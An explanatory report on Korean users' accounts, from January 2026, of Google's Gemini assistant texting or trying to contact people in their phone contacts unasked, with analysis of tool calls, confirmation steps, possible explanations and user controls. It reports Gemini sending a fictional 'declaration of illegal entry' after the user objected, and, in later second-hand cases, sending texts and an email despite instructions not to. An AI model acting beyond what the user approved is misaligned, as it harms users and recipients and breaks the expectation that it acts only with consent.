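# Gemini's unwanted text messages to users' contacts in Korea, January 2026

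## How Gemini sends a text message from an Android phone

In late January 2026, Android users in Korea reported that Gemini, Google's AI assistant, had texted people in their contacts, or had tried to, without their clear consent. In the best-known case, a user was discussing an imaginary illegal entry into China with Gemini, and a made-up "declaration of illegal entry" went to an acquaintance in the early hours. *I Never Sent That*, an article in the Korean business newspaper Asia Business Daily, reports Google's reply that the user may have selected "Yes" on a screen asking whether to send the message. The plausibility of that reply depends partly on how Gemini normally sends a text and when the user can stop it.

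### Chatbots, agents and Google's two assistants

Gemini is both a chatbot and an AI agent. A chatbot only replies with text, so an absurd reply stays on the user's screen unless the user copies it elsewhere. An agent can also operate other software to take actions, such as sending a message or placing a call. Google's *Introducing Gemini, your new personal AI assistant* describes Gemini as "agentic" and able to "complete tasks on your behalf". Gemini can move from chatting to taking actions within a single conversation, without the user opening another app. The name Gemini refers to both the phone app and the language model behind it, which do different jobs when a text is sent.

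Google Assistant, Google's older voice assistant, dates from 2016. Gemini took over its work in stages. In May 2024, Google still listed sending messages as a job that Google Assistant did for Gemini. By April 2025, Google told users that Gemini handled calls and texts "without help from Google Assistant" in languages where it could use communication apps. Both assistants were still available on Android phones at the time of the Korean reports. Google began removing the older one only on September 4, 2026, according to *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini* (Simons, 2026).

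The Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily reported that when a user asks for a message to a particular contact, the system checks for a link with Google Assistant before it sends anything. This seems inconsistent with Google's statement of April 2025, unless Korean was among the languages that Gemini could not yet handle alone. The newspaper may instead have been referring to a setting, though this is a guess. As late as March 2026, Google's main help page on messaging, *Send messages with the Gemini mobile app on Android*, directed users to a menu named "Google Assistant features in Gemini" to share their phone's contacts. In any case, checking that the two programs are linked would not confirm that the user wants to send the message.

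### The request and the draft

The March 2026 version of that help page is the closest in date to the events. In it, Google tells users to open Gemini, ask it to message one of their contacts, and then "follow the on-screen instructions". Users can phrase the request in any way that feels "natural and conversational", for instance by typing "Text" with a name and a message, or "Ask" with a name and a question. According to another Google help text, Google Assistant still handled the first steps of a spoken request in the spring of 2026. It detected the words "Hey Google", matched the voice to the phone's owner and passed the request on to Gemini.

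Gemini sends texts through a Connected App, Google's term for an app or service that Gemini can draw on or act through. Google's list of these includes Gmail, Spotify, WhatsApp, the phone's dialler and one named Messages. Gemini uses a suitable Connected App automatically if one is available, but a user can also choose Messages by typing "@Messages". In Gemini's settings, Messages is a link to the phone's default texting app, which may or may not be Google's own app, Google Messages. The link works from the start if the phone's permissions allow it.

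In Google's main example on the page, the user first asks for help with a message congratulating a contact on a 25th anniversary. Gemini writes one, and the user asks for a haiku instead. The user then tells Gemini, "Send it to [contact name]."

Gemini acts as a writing aid for the first two requests, producing only drafts, and as an agent for the third. Only the wording of the request marks the change, and the model has to work out from the conversation what "it" refers to. This is convenient for sending a haiku, but it also means that one short sentence can be enough to send any text in the chat, including text that the user asked for out of curiosity or as part of a game. The example was already there in January 2025, when Google called the link an "extension", so it was very probably current when the Korean users had their conversations.

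Some of Google's other examples leave more to the model. In one, the user has Gemini draw a knight fighting a giant cat, then tells it to send the picture "to my wife and ask her to print it". The user doesn't supply the wording for the request to print, so the model has to write it. In a similar example from Google's *Make calls with the Gemini mobile app on Android*, the user asks for help negotiating the price of a car, then tells Gemini in the next request in the same chat to call the dealership.

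Gemini can also answer incoming messages from their notifications, through a different Connected App called Utilities. Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities* lists "Reply saying sounds good" as an example of replying and "Reply saying no, but in a nice way" as an example of drafting a reply. The distinction makes sense, since the second prompt leaves the wording open and the user will presumably want to check it. But the two prompts have the same form, so a user who had not read the help page could hardly predict that one sends a reply and the other only drafts it.

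### Matching a name to a contact

To find the phone number of the person named in a request, Gemini uses the phone's contact list, its call and message logs, and the user's past activity in the app. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the privacy answers published with it, these data are used to choose the most helpful app and to help the user "connect with the right person". For people who used Google Assistant to call or text, Google may also import up to 90 days of their earlier requests to it, such as "Send a message to Sasha".

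By default, Gemini uses the app with which it last messaged the same contact, so a request to "text" someone may produce a WhatsApp message. Google's page about sending messages does not explain what Gemini does when two contacts share a name, or when the conversation mentions someone without asking for a message to them. Google does not let Gemini create group chats or write to them through Messages, which limits the possible damage.

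### The tool call

At this point the model has a text and a recipient, but it cannot send the message itself, because a language model only produces output that another program has to act on. It usually does this through a tool call, a structured request that the model writes and ordinary software carries out. Google documents this mechanism, which it calls "function calling", for programmers who build their own products on its models. Google's *Introduction to function calling* gives the term as another name for tool use.

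The procedure that Google sets out for those programmers has four steps:

1. The programmer describes each available function to the model: its name, what it does and what information it needs. A function for scheduling meetings, for example, needs the attendees, a date, a time and a topic.
2. The application sends the model the user's request together with these descriptions. The model either answers in ordinary text or returns a function call, with the required information filled in.
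3. The application reads the call and runs the function. Google stresses that the model "doesn't execute the function itself".
4. The application reports the result to the model, which then writes a reply for the user.

In Google's worked example, a user says "Turn the lights down to a romantic level", and the model returns a call to a smart lamp function with the brightness at 25 out of 100 and the colour set to "warm". The model inferred both values from the word "romantic". Such inference makes these systems pleasant to use, but it can also add details to an action that nobody specified.

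Google has not published the corresponding code for the Gemini app, so this description of how it sends texts is an inference. A function for sending a text would need at least a recipient and a body. The model would fill in both and decide whether to call the function. The developer documentation says the model decides based on whether a call "would be helpful", which is a looser test than whether the user has asked for one. A programmer can restrict calls further by writing a stricter description of the function or adding checks in the application, and Google may well have done so in its own app.

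A screenshot of a chat with Gemini does not prove that a text was sent, because the model's reply and the sending are separate events. The model normally writes a sentence such as "I have sent your message" after the software has reported back, but it can also write one when no message has gone out. The record in the phone's messaging app or on the recipient's phone is better evidence.

### The confirmation step

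After the model makes a tool call, the system can ask the user to approve the action before carrying it out. This is called the confirmation step.

There are two common ways to build a confirmation step. The application can hold the tool call, show the recipient and the text in a box, and send the message only if the user taps a button. A puzzled or angry reply typed into the chat then has no effect on the waiting message. Alternatively, the model can ask in the chat and make the call if it interprets the user's next message as a yes, so a puzzled or angry reply could trigger the message if the model misreads it.

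Neither version appears on Google's page about sending messages from a phone. The closest line in March 2026 was the one about following the on-screen instructions, which could refer to a confirmation, a request for permissions, or something else. By June Google had revised the page slightly. It had adopted the term "Connected Apps", noted that the feature did not work in Live chats (Gemini's spoken, real-time conversations) and moved the setting for sharing contacts out of the Google Assistant menu, but had added nothing about confirmation. The equivalent instructions for WhatsApp, still online in November 2026, don't mention confirmation either.

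Google describes a confirmation step for messages sent from cars. According to *Send and receive messages*, a help page for Android Auto, the system that puts a phone's functions on a car's display, the assistant repeats the message aloud and asks whether the driver is ready to send it. The driver can then send, cancel or change it. As of April 2026, the page said this of both Gemini and Google Assistant. Drivers especially need this step because they should not be reading a screen, so Gemini may not do the same on a phone.

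Google makes a weaker promise about screen automation, a test feature in which Gemini operates other apps by tapping through their screens. In *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, Google writes that Gemini "aims to ask" for confirmation before certain actions, including sending a message to a taxi driver, but that its safeguards do not guarantee protection against all risks. Screen automation does not work on apps available as Connected Apps, so this promise does not cover an ordinary text sent through Messages.

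By October 2026, Google also offered a general setting for how often Gemini asks permission before it acts, with the options "Don't allow", "Allow once", "Allow for this chat" and "Always allow". In the document describing this setting, Google warned that Gemini can make mistakes such as "sharing your data with third parties unexpectedly". Google did not specify whether the setting covers text messages, and the document dates from nine months after the Korean reports.

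The best evidence that the phone app had a confirmation step in January 2026 is therefore Google's own reply to those reports, which mentions a confirmation screen and a "Yes". The user in the main report also said that Gemini had asked for confirmation, so both sides agree that it asked before sending the message. The newspaper's account of Google's reply does not make clear whether the screen showed the full text and the recipient's name, whether "Yes" was a button or a typed answer, or what Gemini would have done with a reply that was neither yes nor no.

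### Handover and delivery

Once the software carries out the tool call, the message goes to the phone's default app for SMS, the mobile networks' standard text-message service. Google documents this handover and notes that messages created with Gemini are not end-to-end encrypted, so the companies that carry them could in principle read them. The text comes from the user's own number and looks to the recipient like any other text from that person, with no sign that an AI wrote or initiated it.

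Once the phone sends the message to a message centre at the mobile operator, Google no longer controls it. The centre forwards the message to the recipient's phone, or stores it and tries again later if that phone is off or out of range. The SMS standard includes a command for deleting a message that is still waiting at the centre, but ordinary texting apps don't offer it to users, and the wait usually lasts only seconds if the recipient's phone is on. After delivery, the recipient's phone holds its own copy, which the sender cannot remove through SMS. Deleting the conversation on the sender's phone deletes only the sender's copy. With RCS, a newer standard that many Android phones use when both sides support it, some apps let the sender delete a message from both phones, although the recipient may have read it by then.

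## What Korean users reported in January 2026

### A's account

The main report comes from one Android user, whom Asia Business Daily calls A because Korean newspapers commonly use a single letter for private people they don't name. A told the story on social media, and the newspaper covered it in an article that cites the AI industry as of January 29, 2026. The article doesn't date the text message and says only that A had posted "recently", so the incident could have happened days or weeks earlier.

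By A's account, the conversation was about a hypothetical scenario in which someone enters China illegally, and Gemini wrote a "declaration of illegal entry" as part of it. Gemini then "suddenly said it would send the declaration and asked for confirmation", A wrote. Taken aback, A replied, "Why would you send that?" Gemini immediately texted it, in the early morning hours, to an acquaintance A was not particularly close to.

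A's complaint is that Gemini proposed the message unprompted, asked for approval, and sent it without getting a yes. A's reply, "Why would you send that?", was not strictly a no, but most people would hear it as an objection, or at least as a question to answer before doing anything else.

It is unclear from the account why Gemini chose this acquaintance. A may have mentioned the person earlier in the conversation, perhaps as a character in the scenario, which would largely explain the choice. If not, Gemini picked a name from the phone's contacts for no apparent reason, which would be a different and more worrying fault.

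The newspaper does not report how the acquaintance reacted. Someone who barely knew A would have had much less reason than a close friend to guess that an early-morning confession to a border crime, sent from A's own number, was a joke or a mistake.

### What the declaration was

Some English versions of the story mistranslate the document's name as "smuggling declaration", which suggests a customs form for illicit goods. The Korean word, 밀입국 (*miripguk*), combines a syllable meaning "secret" with the ordinary word for entering a country, and refers to a person secretly crossing a border. The word for smuggling goods is 밀수 (*milsu*). The confusion is understandable because English uses "smuggling" for both people and goods.

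Another translation, "illegal immigration", is closer but too broad. The Korean word refers only to entering a country illegally, while the English term also includes overstaying a visa after entering legally.

In English, "declaration" can mean either a form that a traveller hands to an official or a solemn public statement. Korean has separate words for the two. Either meaning would fit a game about sneaking into China. The difference hardly matters to the recipient, who would read both as a statement by A about something A had done or was about to do.

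### A second version with more detail

A more colourful version appears in an undated web article by Editor J, in *Gemini Reliability Crisis*. It mentions an announcement that Google made on March 3, 2026, so it is at least a month younger than the newspaper's report. The two accounts compare as follows:

| Detail | Asia Business Daily | Editor J |
|---|---|---|
| Time | "Early morning hours" | 5 a.m. |
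| Recipient | An acquaintance, not close to A | A work colleague |
| The text | A declaration of illegal entry into China | The same, but addressed to China's president, Xi Jinping, with statements about "arriving in a small boat" and the user's signature |
| The user's reply to Gemini | "Why would you send that?" | Not mentioned |
| How the writer presents the send | As A's claim | As fact |

None of the extra details contradicts the newspaper. Korean speakers usually call the hours between midnight and dawn 새벽 (*saebyeok*), often translated as "early morning". That includes 5 a.m. A colleague can also be an acquaintance someone isn't close to. The details could well come from A's original post, which may have been longer than the newspaper's summary.

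People retelling the story could also have introduced them. Editor J credits only unnamed "reports in Korea". One sentence in the article, on the risk of "sensitive content being delivered to unintended recipients", nearly repeats a sentence in the newspaper's English version. Editor J probably worked from that report or from a common source, so the agreement between the two accounts is not independent confirmation that the text was sent.

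Other details also give reason for caution about the second version. Editor J writes of "unauthorized text messages" going to "users' real contacts", but describes only one message that was sent. The article also says the incident was one of several Gemini failures "within just a few weeks", but one of them, a bug that made Gemini call itself a disgrace 86 times in a row, was already in the news in August 2025.

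The small boat and the letter to Xi are therefore plausible but unconfirmed. If the letter is real, the choice of recipient is even odder, because it went to someone other than the person named in it.

### The other reports

After A's story spread, other Android users described similar experiences, and Asia Business Daily quotes two of them. One said that Gemini "suddenly went out of control" during a conversation and tried to call the National Human Rights Commission, an independent state body that takes complaints about discrimination and human rights abuses. The other said they had asked Gemini for advice about a crush, and it tried to message that person directly.

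The newspaper does not report what the first user had been talking about. It may have been a grievance, since the Commission would be a reasonable suggestion for someone who felt mistreated. It is normal for a chatbot to suggest that a user call the Commission, but not to place the call itself. The second case is similar, since someone who asks what to say to a crush is often still deciding whether to say anything, and a message sent too early could do real damage.

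In both of these reports, however, Gemini only tried to act. Neither user is quoted as saying that the call connected or that the crush received anything. Of the three reports, only A's describes a message that was sent.

"Tried" could describe several different events:

- Gemini offered in the chat to call or text someone, and the user declined.
- Gemini prepared the call or text and showed it on a confirmation screen, and the user cancelled.
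- Gemini started the call, and the user hung up before anyone answered.
- Gemini attempted the action, and it failed for a technical reason, such as a missing permission or phone number.

In the first two, the confirmation step prevented anything from being sent, though the user may have been startled. The third would be about as serious as A's case, since only luck or quick reflexes would have changed the outcome. The fourth would also be serious, because only an accident would have stopped the action. The short quotations in the newspaper are consistent with all four.

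The two reports therefore support only the first half of A's account, in which Gemini turned a conversation into an action that nobody requested. They don't support the second half, in which Gemini went ahead after a reply that was not a yes. Proposing an unrequested action is still a fault even when the user stops it, since each proposal is another chance to approve something by mistake.

### The evidence behind the reports

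Asia Business Daily did not publish a screenshot of A's conversation, a log from the phone or a statement from the acquaintance. Like A, the other two users are anonymous, and the newspaper gives only one sentence from each.

Timestamped screenshots of the chat and the sent message, if they exist, would help show whether anything happened between A's question and the message being sent. The acquaintance could confirm what the message said and when it arrived, but not what happened in the chat.

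Even without such records, A's basic claim is fairly believable. In its reply, Google said the user may have selected "Yes" and did not dispute that a message went out. A also said that Gemini asked first, which weakens the complaint, and someone inventing a story about a rogue assistant would more likely have left that out. But the story is very funny, and funny stories spread on social media whether or not they are accurate. A was also recalling a surprising exchange, and could easily have forgotten a tap on the screen or misremembered the order of events. It seems likely that a text was sent, but much less certain that A did nothing to approve it.

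The reports also cannot show how often this happens. Calculating a rate requires the number of incidents and the number of occasions on which one could have occurred, and neither is available. The newspaper mentions only "some users". People don't post about every incident, and some may never have noticed that a message went out. Three posts would mean nine incidents if one affected person in three posted, but 3,000 if only one in a thousand did. The reports could also overstate the number of incidents, because the two further reports appeared after A's story had become popular, when users had a reason to reinterpret an ordinary prompt as a near miss or to make something up.

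The second count depends on which problem one wants to measure. Measuring how often Gemini proposes unwanted messages would require the number of conversations in which nobody had asked it to contact anyone. Measuring A's more specific complaint would require the number of times users answered a confirmation request with something other than a clear yes or no. Such replies probably occur in a small fraction of all conversations, so a fault could be very rare per conversation and still be common among users who reply as A did. Google may be able to work out these figures from its own records, but it has not published any.

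### How the press treated the story

Asia Business Daily presents the events as A's claims in the body of its article, but its headline calls the texts a mystery and names AI as the "culprit". The headline also presents "I Never Sent That" as a quotation, though those words do not appear in the body.

The newspaper treated the incident mainly as a warning about AI agents in general. It reported concerns that user controls and safety mechanisms are insufficient, a belief that malfunctions and unintended actions will inevitably become more common as agents spread, and growing calls for "institutional and technical safeguards". It attributed these views to "the industry" without naming a company, researcher or official who held them. Korean business news often attributes views this way, which makes it hard to tell whether there was a wide debate or the reporter had spoken to a couple of people.

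The most specific risk the article raises is that a user could approve a message "unknowingly" in the middle of a conversation. Editor J agrees, arguing that the possibility of unintentional approval "is itself the problem". On this view, showing that A had technically said yes would not settle the matter. A confirmation step is meant to establish what the user wants, and an approval given unknowingly doesn't do that.

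## Google's reply and the possible explanations

### What Google said

Two English paraphrases of Google's reply are available. Asia Business Daily reported that Google said the user may have selected "Yes" on the confirmation screen. According to Editor J, Google Korea said that the user may have answered "yes" when Gemini asked whether to send the message, or may have tapped the "send" button, and that Gemini does not send messages without the user's prior consent. Editor J does not link to a Korean original, so the newspaper's version is safer to rely on where the two differ.

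The two versions differ on how a user can approve a message. The newspaper mentions only a screen with a "Yes" on it. If that was the only way to approve the message, nothing A typed into the chat could have sent it unless the screen failed. In Editor J's version, an answer in the chat also counts as approval, so Gemini could have misread what A typed there.

Google said "may have," which describes a possibility. Google did not say in either version that it had looked at A's chat or found a recorded approval. It may have been unable to look, because A told the story on social media and Google would have needed to know which account was A's.

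The sentence about prior consent, if Google did say it, describes how Gemini is supposed to work and doesn't show that it worked that way on this occasion. "Consent" is also a little vague. It most naturally means that the user approves each message, but it could also mean that the user had earlier given the Google app permission to send texts. Neither version mentions an investigation, a fault or a fix.

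### Where A and Google disagree

A and Google agree that Gemini asked first. A remembers replying only "Why would you send that?", while Google suggests that A said yes or tapped to confirm.

Google and A could both be telling the truth. A could have typed the question and also touched a button without noticing. If A was speaking to the phone, the phone could have misrecognized what A said. Or the software could have recorded A's question as a yes. A Google employee who checked the records would then find an approval and report in good faith that the user had given one. The two accounts are incompatible only if Gemini sent the message with no approval, real or recorded.

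Four explanations remain worth testing. All are inferred from the two accounts and from how such software usually works, because neither A nor Google has published a record of the conversation.

### A tap by mistake, or an unintended yes

A may have pressed the wrong button. Users normally submit a typed reply to a chatbot by tapping a send icon next to the text box. If Gemini was also showing the draft with its own "send" button, the screen had two send buttons, one for replying to Gemini and one for texting the acquaintance. Someone startled and up before dawn could easily hit the wrong one.

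In that case A would have seen the message go out at about the moment of replying, which is close to A's description. The order is slightly different, though, because after A hit the wrong button, the question would still have been in the text box and A would have had to tap again to submit it. So A must have either misremembered the order or touched the button just after submitting the question. Either would be an ordinary mistake, given how quick and surprising the event was. The bigger weakness is that the layout is a guess, since Google's help page about sending messages does not describe any such button.

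The second explanation is that A typed or said something that could be read as yes. A plain, typed "yes" is unlikely, because A could have found it by scrolling up, and few people would then post the story. An ambiguous yes is more plausible. The Korean words for yes, 네 (*ne*, polite) and 응 (*eung*, casual), also mean something like "what?" or "huh?" when said with a rising tone. A startled Korean speaker might well say "응? Why would you send that?", and if the phone's speech recognition left out the first question mark, the transcript would begin with a yes. The newspaper does not report whether A was typing or speaking.

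A single question from Gemini could also have covered two actions, such as finishing the declaration and sending it. Someone absorbed in the story might say yes while thinking only of the first. A would then remember the later objection but forget the earlier yes, because the question hadn't seemed to be about sending anything.

### An objection read as approval

The third explanation, that the software treated A's objection to Gemini's prompt as permission, fits A's account best because the whole account could then be true.

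A person who answers a yes-or-no question with "Why would you send that?" may want to know the reason before deciding, and the right response is to give it and wait. Or the question may be rhetorical and mean that there is no reason to send the message, in which case the right response is to drop the idea. A's surprise suggests the question was rhetorical, but the message should remain unsent in both cases.

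Software could still interpret A's reply as a yes in several ways. The crudest is to look for key words, because the reply contains the verb "send". Korean adds to the risk because the casual verb form 보내 can be a statement, a question or a command, depending on tone and context. A natural casual way to put A's question is 그걸 왜 보내? (*geugeol wae bonae?*), literally "that, why send?" Speech recognition sometimes drops a syllable, and without 왜, "why", the sentence can be an order to "send that". The newspaper's English article doesn't include A's original Korean wording, and A may have used a longer form that doesn't have this problem. A language model that received the whole sentence would also be unlikely to interpret it as a command.

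Another possibility is that the software went ahead because A had not said no. When a reply is neither yes nor no, a program that asks for approval in a chat can ask again, cancel, or carry on. Carrying on is a bad choice for a text message, but it has some appeal because people often approve things without saying yes, with replies such as "Looks good" or "add a smiley at the end". If a language model interprets the reply, this behaviour could arise without a programmer choosing it. The model's interpretation also depends on the rest of the conversation, and if everything up to that point has been heading towards sending the declaration, one puzzled question may not be enough to prevent it.

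The hypothetical scenario may also have contributed. In a story, one character can ask "Why would you send that?" and the other can send it anyway. If the model treated A's reply as another line in the story, it might have continued with the next event.

All of these variants fit A's account, in which A saw a request for confirmation, objected, and then saw a notice that the message had been sent. Gemini might also have answered the question, but A does not mention an answer.

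The main argument against this explanation, that current language models understand a question like A's almost every time, is weaker than it looks. So many people use Gemini that an error occurring once in a million such replies could still produce one viral story, and nobody posts about the times when it correctly sent nothing. The mistaken tap could also be rare and still produce such a story, because people who hit the wrong button without realising it will also tell a story like A's.

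### A confirmation step that did not work

The fourth explanation is that no software was holding the message for A's approval. This is consistent with A's statement that Gemini asked for confirmation, because a language model can write "Shall I send this?" as ordinary chat text whether or not any software is waiting for the answer. The model might have written the question and made the tool call in the same turn, so that the text was sent while A was still reading. Or the app might have been supposed to stop the call and show a confirmation screen, but failed to.

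A firm "no" would very probably have stopped the message if the software misread A's reply, but it would have made no difference if the question and the call came in the same turn. A couldn't have known at the time which had happened, except perhaps by noticing that the text was sent before the reply.

Of the possible explanations, this one most directly contradicts Google's statement about prior consent. A widespread failure of the confirmation step would probably have led to many reports of messages that were actually sent, but two of the three users the newspaper quoted said only that Gemini "tried" to contact someone. A fault that affected only certain phones or versions of the app would attract less notice.

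Such safeguards can fail. According to the OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android*, an AI-generated summary, researchers at the security company SafeBreach found a flaw in Gemini, since patched, that could lead to unauthorised actions. Exploiting the flaw required an attacker, and A's account contains no sign of one.

On the known facts, a mistaken tap and a misread objection seem the most likely explanations, and about equally so. A mistaken tap requires A to have missed or forgotten something small. A misread objection requires an unusual error by Gemini, and it also requires that a reply in the chat could count as approval, for which the only evidence is Editor J's version of Google's statement. The ambiguous yes is the next most likely, mostly because it depends on unreported details of what A said.

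### What the records would show

Three of A's records could help settle the matter: the chat history in the Gemini app, the activity record in A's Google account, and the log of sent texts on the phone. The table shows what each would probably contain.

| Explanation | Chat history | Activity record | SMS log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tapped "send" by mistake | No yes; A's question may come after the notice that the text has gone | A's question and its time, but probably not the tap | A text sent at the moment of the tap, possibly before A's question |
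| A typed or said something that meant yes | A yes, or a transcript that contains one | The same words, with the time | A text sent just after the yes |
| The software took an objection as approval | Gemini's request, A's question, then the notice; no yes | A's question and its time | A text sent seconds after the question |
| No working confirmation step | Gemini's request and no approval; the notice may come before A's question | A's question and its time, but no approval | A text sent at any point after Gemini's request, possibly before A's question |

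The SMS log alone is of little use, because under every explanation it would show one text from A's number to the acquaintance. Comparing the time of that text with the time of A's question would help. If the text was sent before the question, the question can't have triggered it, and the remaining explanations are a tap, an earlier yes or a missing confirmation step. If the text was sent a few seconds after the question and the chat contains no yes, the best explanation is a misread objection, although A could still have tapped the button in those few seconds.

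So A's own records might not be enough to tell which of the two most likely explanations is right. A record from Google of whether the approval came as a tap or as the model's interpretation of a reply would be enough, and Google may have one. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, companies can usually see the contents of messages that people compose with these AI tools.

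The activity record may not exist. 9to5Google's *No, Gemini is not making a ‘concerning’ privacy change* explains that Google saves a user's prompts in an activity log only when a setting called Gemini Apps Activity is on, and that Google decided to let Gemini work with Messages even when it is off. By June 2026 Google was calling the setting Keep Activity and listed connected smart watches as the only case where it must be on to send an ordinary text.

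An expert can't easily recover the conversation from the phone either. In a forensic study, Kim et al. found that the phone's system log replaces Gemini prompts and replies with "REDACTED", so an investigator needs an export from Google Takeout, the service for downloading account data. If the user had turned off activity saving, that export would presumably lack the conversation too. Screenshots may then be the only evidence of what the user and Gemini wrote.

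### A fault in the texting app

A text can also reach the wrong person without any decision by an AI. In late August 2026, users of Google Messages, Google's texting app, reported that it was inserting old texts from unrelated conversations into new ones. Android Authority's *Google Messages has a weird bug that’s sending old texts* (2026) describes a user who tried to confirm a dog's vet appointment and instead sent an old message about a sensitive family matter. Another user said the app had attached an old message about sex to a text to their mother.

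The reports came from owners of Pixel and Samsung phones, some with RCS on and some with it off. Restarting the phone or reinstalling the app did not reliably help. Android Authority gives no cause, but none of the reports involves a chat with Gemini, so the likely explanation is an ordinary software fault.

This fault probably doesn't explain A's case. It came seven months later and re-sent texts that already existed in other conversations, while the declaration was new. A different fault in the texting app could in principle have sent Gemini's draft to the wrong contact. That would explain the odd recipient, but not why the message was sent at all.

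Google also handled the two problems differently. It asked at least one Messages user for screenshots and an in-app report, passed them to its engineers, and was rolling out a fix by September 2. By then many users were describing the same fault, which makes a problem much easier to find than a single anonymous story does.

### Why Gemini offered to send a real message

All four explanations cover only what happened after Gemini offered to send the declaration. The offer is arguably stranger, because A was discussing an imaginary journey and, by A's account, hadn't asked Gemini to send anything. Google has not explained the offer, so what follows is also inference.

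If the model can call a function for sending texts, that function is available whether the user is organising a party or inventing a story. The model can therefore make an unrequested tool call, using the function when nobody has asked it to. An offer to send something is a milder form of the same error, since the model has identified a call as useful but has not yet made it.

The declaration probably made this error more likely. Declarations are written to be submitted, and in the text that language models learn from, people who finish a letter or an application usually send it. A short story about crossing the border would have given the model less reason to send anything. The user who asked for advice about a crush was in a similar position to A, because people who get advice on what to say to someone often go on to say it.

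The pretence is also hard to carry over to a tool call. If the model writes "I have sent your declaration to the border police" in a story, nothing happens. But the software that carries out a tool call treats the call as real unless the developer adds a check, so the model has to keep track of what is fictional. That is easy just after the user has written "imagine that", but harder thirty messages later, when the user may be writing in the first person about arriving by boat and each sentence, read alone, looks sincere.

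An imaginary declaration would be addressed to an imaginary official, or to Xi Jinping if Editor J's version is right, and A presumably had neither in the phone's contacts. Since a text needs a real number, the software that matches names to contacts may have picked the nearest entry, perhaps someone whose saved name or job title resembled a word in the declaration. This is a guess, but it would explain why the text went to someone A hardly knew.

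Google could reduce such offers by allowing Gemini to propose a text only when the user's latest message clearly asks for one and names the recipient. But this would miss indirect requests, which are common. Someone who tells an assistant "Mum should know I'll be late" probably wants it to offer a text, and Google encourages users to ask in whatever way feels natural. If Gemini treats more kinds of sentence as requests, it will more often mistake a line in a story, or a remark from someone still wondering what to say, for one.

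## A draft sent to a manager, and the settings that stop Gemini from texting

According to Workalizer's *Critical Gemini AI Error*, a user of Google's support forum was drafting a message about a medical situation when Gemini texted an informal draft to the user's manager. Unlike the Korean user who asked about a crush, this user had apparently already decided to write to someone. By the user's account, Gemini skipped the confirmation step and sent the text despite a saved instruction never to send messages. The user tried to undo or delete the text but couldn't, as one would expect with SMS.

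The account is second-hand, and there seems to be no other report of the case. Workalizer sells tools for monitoring Google Workspace, Google's set of office programs, so it has an interest in making such incidents sound alarming. Its undated article paraphrases the forum thread without quoting the user or mentioning which country they were in. The article cites no phone logs and no reply from Google, though labels such as "Confirmation Bypass" and "Constraint Violation" make it look like the result of an investigation.

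If the account is accurate, this case is worse than A's in one way, because this user says Gemini never asked for confirmation, while A remembers it asking. The choice of recipient is less strange, though. Workalizer describes an unrefined draft that went out as a finished message, which suggests that the user meant to write to the manager eventually and that Gemini sent the message too early.

A misread request could explain the timing. Someone who types "text my manager that I need an operation" may want the message sent or only want help wording it, and Google's help page lists that phrasing as a way to send a message. But a misreading would not explain the missing confirmation.

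Workalizer's *Gemini Sent an Email Without Permission?* describes a similar case. A user asked Gemini to "draft me an email to send to this website", and Gemini prepared one. The user then wrote, "Just give it to me in copy paste format," and Gemini sent the email. The word "send" in the first request may have misled the model, but the second request was about as clear as most people would make it. Because both stories come from the same vendor, they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

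### Why a saved instruction is not a lock

Google doesn't offer saved instructions as a way to block actions, though many people would expect the one in the manager case to work. The feature lets users store facts and preferences for later chats, and its stated purpose is to get more helpful responses. Google called it "Saved info" and had renamed it "Instructions" in most places by October 2026. Google's examples in *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* include "Always give me vegetarian recipes" and "Remember that I don't own a car".

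Google has not published how the app applies these instructions. Such features usually add the saved text to what the model reads before it replies. If Gemini does the same, the effect of "Never send messages" depends on how the model interprets it alongside the rest of the conversation. The instruction probably makes an unwanted text less likely, but can't rule one out.

Such an instruction is also ambiguous. Suppose a user saves "never send messages" in March and writes "text Mum that I'm late" in June. Most people would want the newer request to win. But a model that lets new requests override old preferences will also override the ban when it misreads a request for a draft as a request to send, so the ban is most likely to fail in the situation the user saved it for.

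Android keeps a record of which sensitive functions each app may use, such as the camera, the microphone or SMS. When an app tries to send a text, Android checks the record and blocks the text if the user has not granted the SMS permission. The language model takes no part in this check, so the block works even if the model misunderstands the chat.

A saved instruction takes almost no effort and does little harm. Gemini may sometimes decline to send a text that the user wants sent, but the bigger danger is that a user who trusts the instruction won't bother with the stronger controls.

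### Disconnecting Messages

The next strongest control is to disconnect Messages in Gemini's Connected Apps settings. Gemini can still help write a text, but the user has to copy it into a texting app to send it. This is a small loss for someone who mainly wants help with wording.

Disconnecting Messages is a stronger safeguard than a saved instruction because it changes what Google's software lets the model do. It is a weaker safeguard than a permission because Google's software enforces it and the user can reverse it from inside a chat. If someone types "@Messages" while the app is disconnected, Google offers to connect it again. Google's general page on Connected Apps is less specific, saying that an app named in this way will "either be connected or Gemini will ask for your permission to connect it".

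A user who has disconnected Messages may therefore still see a prompt to reconnect it during a conversation and approve it without much thought, which is one possible explanation for A's case. Reconnecting the app would not send a text by itself, but it would allow Gemini to send texts again.

The switch has also failed at least once. In July 2026, *Google's Gemini lets strangers send messages from your locked Android phone* (Cluley, 2026) described a flaw that let someone holding a locked phone send messages through Gemini and reconnect apps the owner had disconnected. Google told reporters it would release a fix that week.

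### Denying access to SMS and contacts

The strongest of these controls is to deny the SMS permission, which Gemini needs to use Messages, according to Google's help page. To do this, a user opens the phone's settings, chooses Apps, Google, Permissions and then SMS, and selects "Don't allow". Fred SR, a community expert who answered the user in the manager case, recommended this step, according to Workalizer.

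The permission belongs to the Google app because that app contains the working parts of Gemini, and the separate Gemini icon is little more than a shortcut. This arrangement confuses people. In July 2025, a developer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI warned on X that Gemini had full access to the camera, microphone and location, and that users couldn't remove it. Android Authority's *Yes, you can disable Gemini permissions on your Android phone* (2025) showed that they could, by changing the Google app's permissions instead.

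As a test, the writer denied the Google app access to the microphone and then tapped the microphone icon in Gemini. A message appeared with instructions to restore the permission in the phone's settings. The test did not cover texting, but Android handles the SMS permission in a similar way, so denying that permission should have the same result.

The change affects the whole Google app, not just Gemini. Without the microphone permission, for example, users also lose ordinary voice search. Denying the SMS permission should matter less to most people, since few use the Google app for texts except through Gemini. They can still read and write texts in their usual texting app, which has its own permission.

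Fred SR also advised denying access to Contacts. In January 2025 that would also have stopped Gemini from texting, because Google then required both the SMS and Contacts permissions for Messages. By June 2026 Google required only SMS and described Contacts as optional, "for a better experience". Without that permission, Gemini could still find people whose details the user had synced to a Google Account, and many Android users sync all their contacts.

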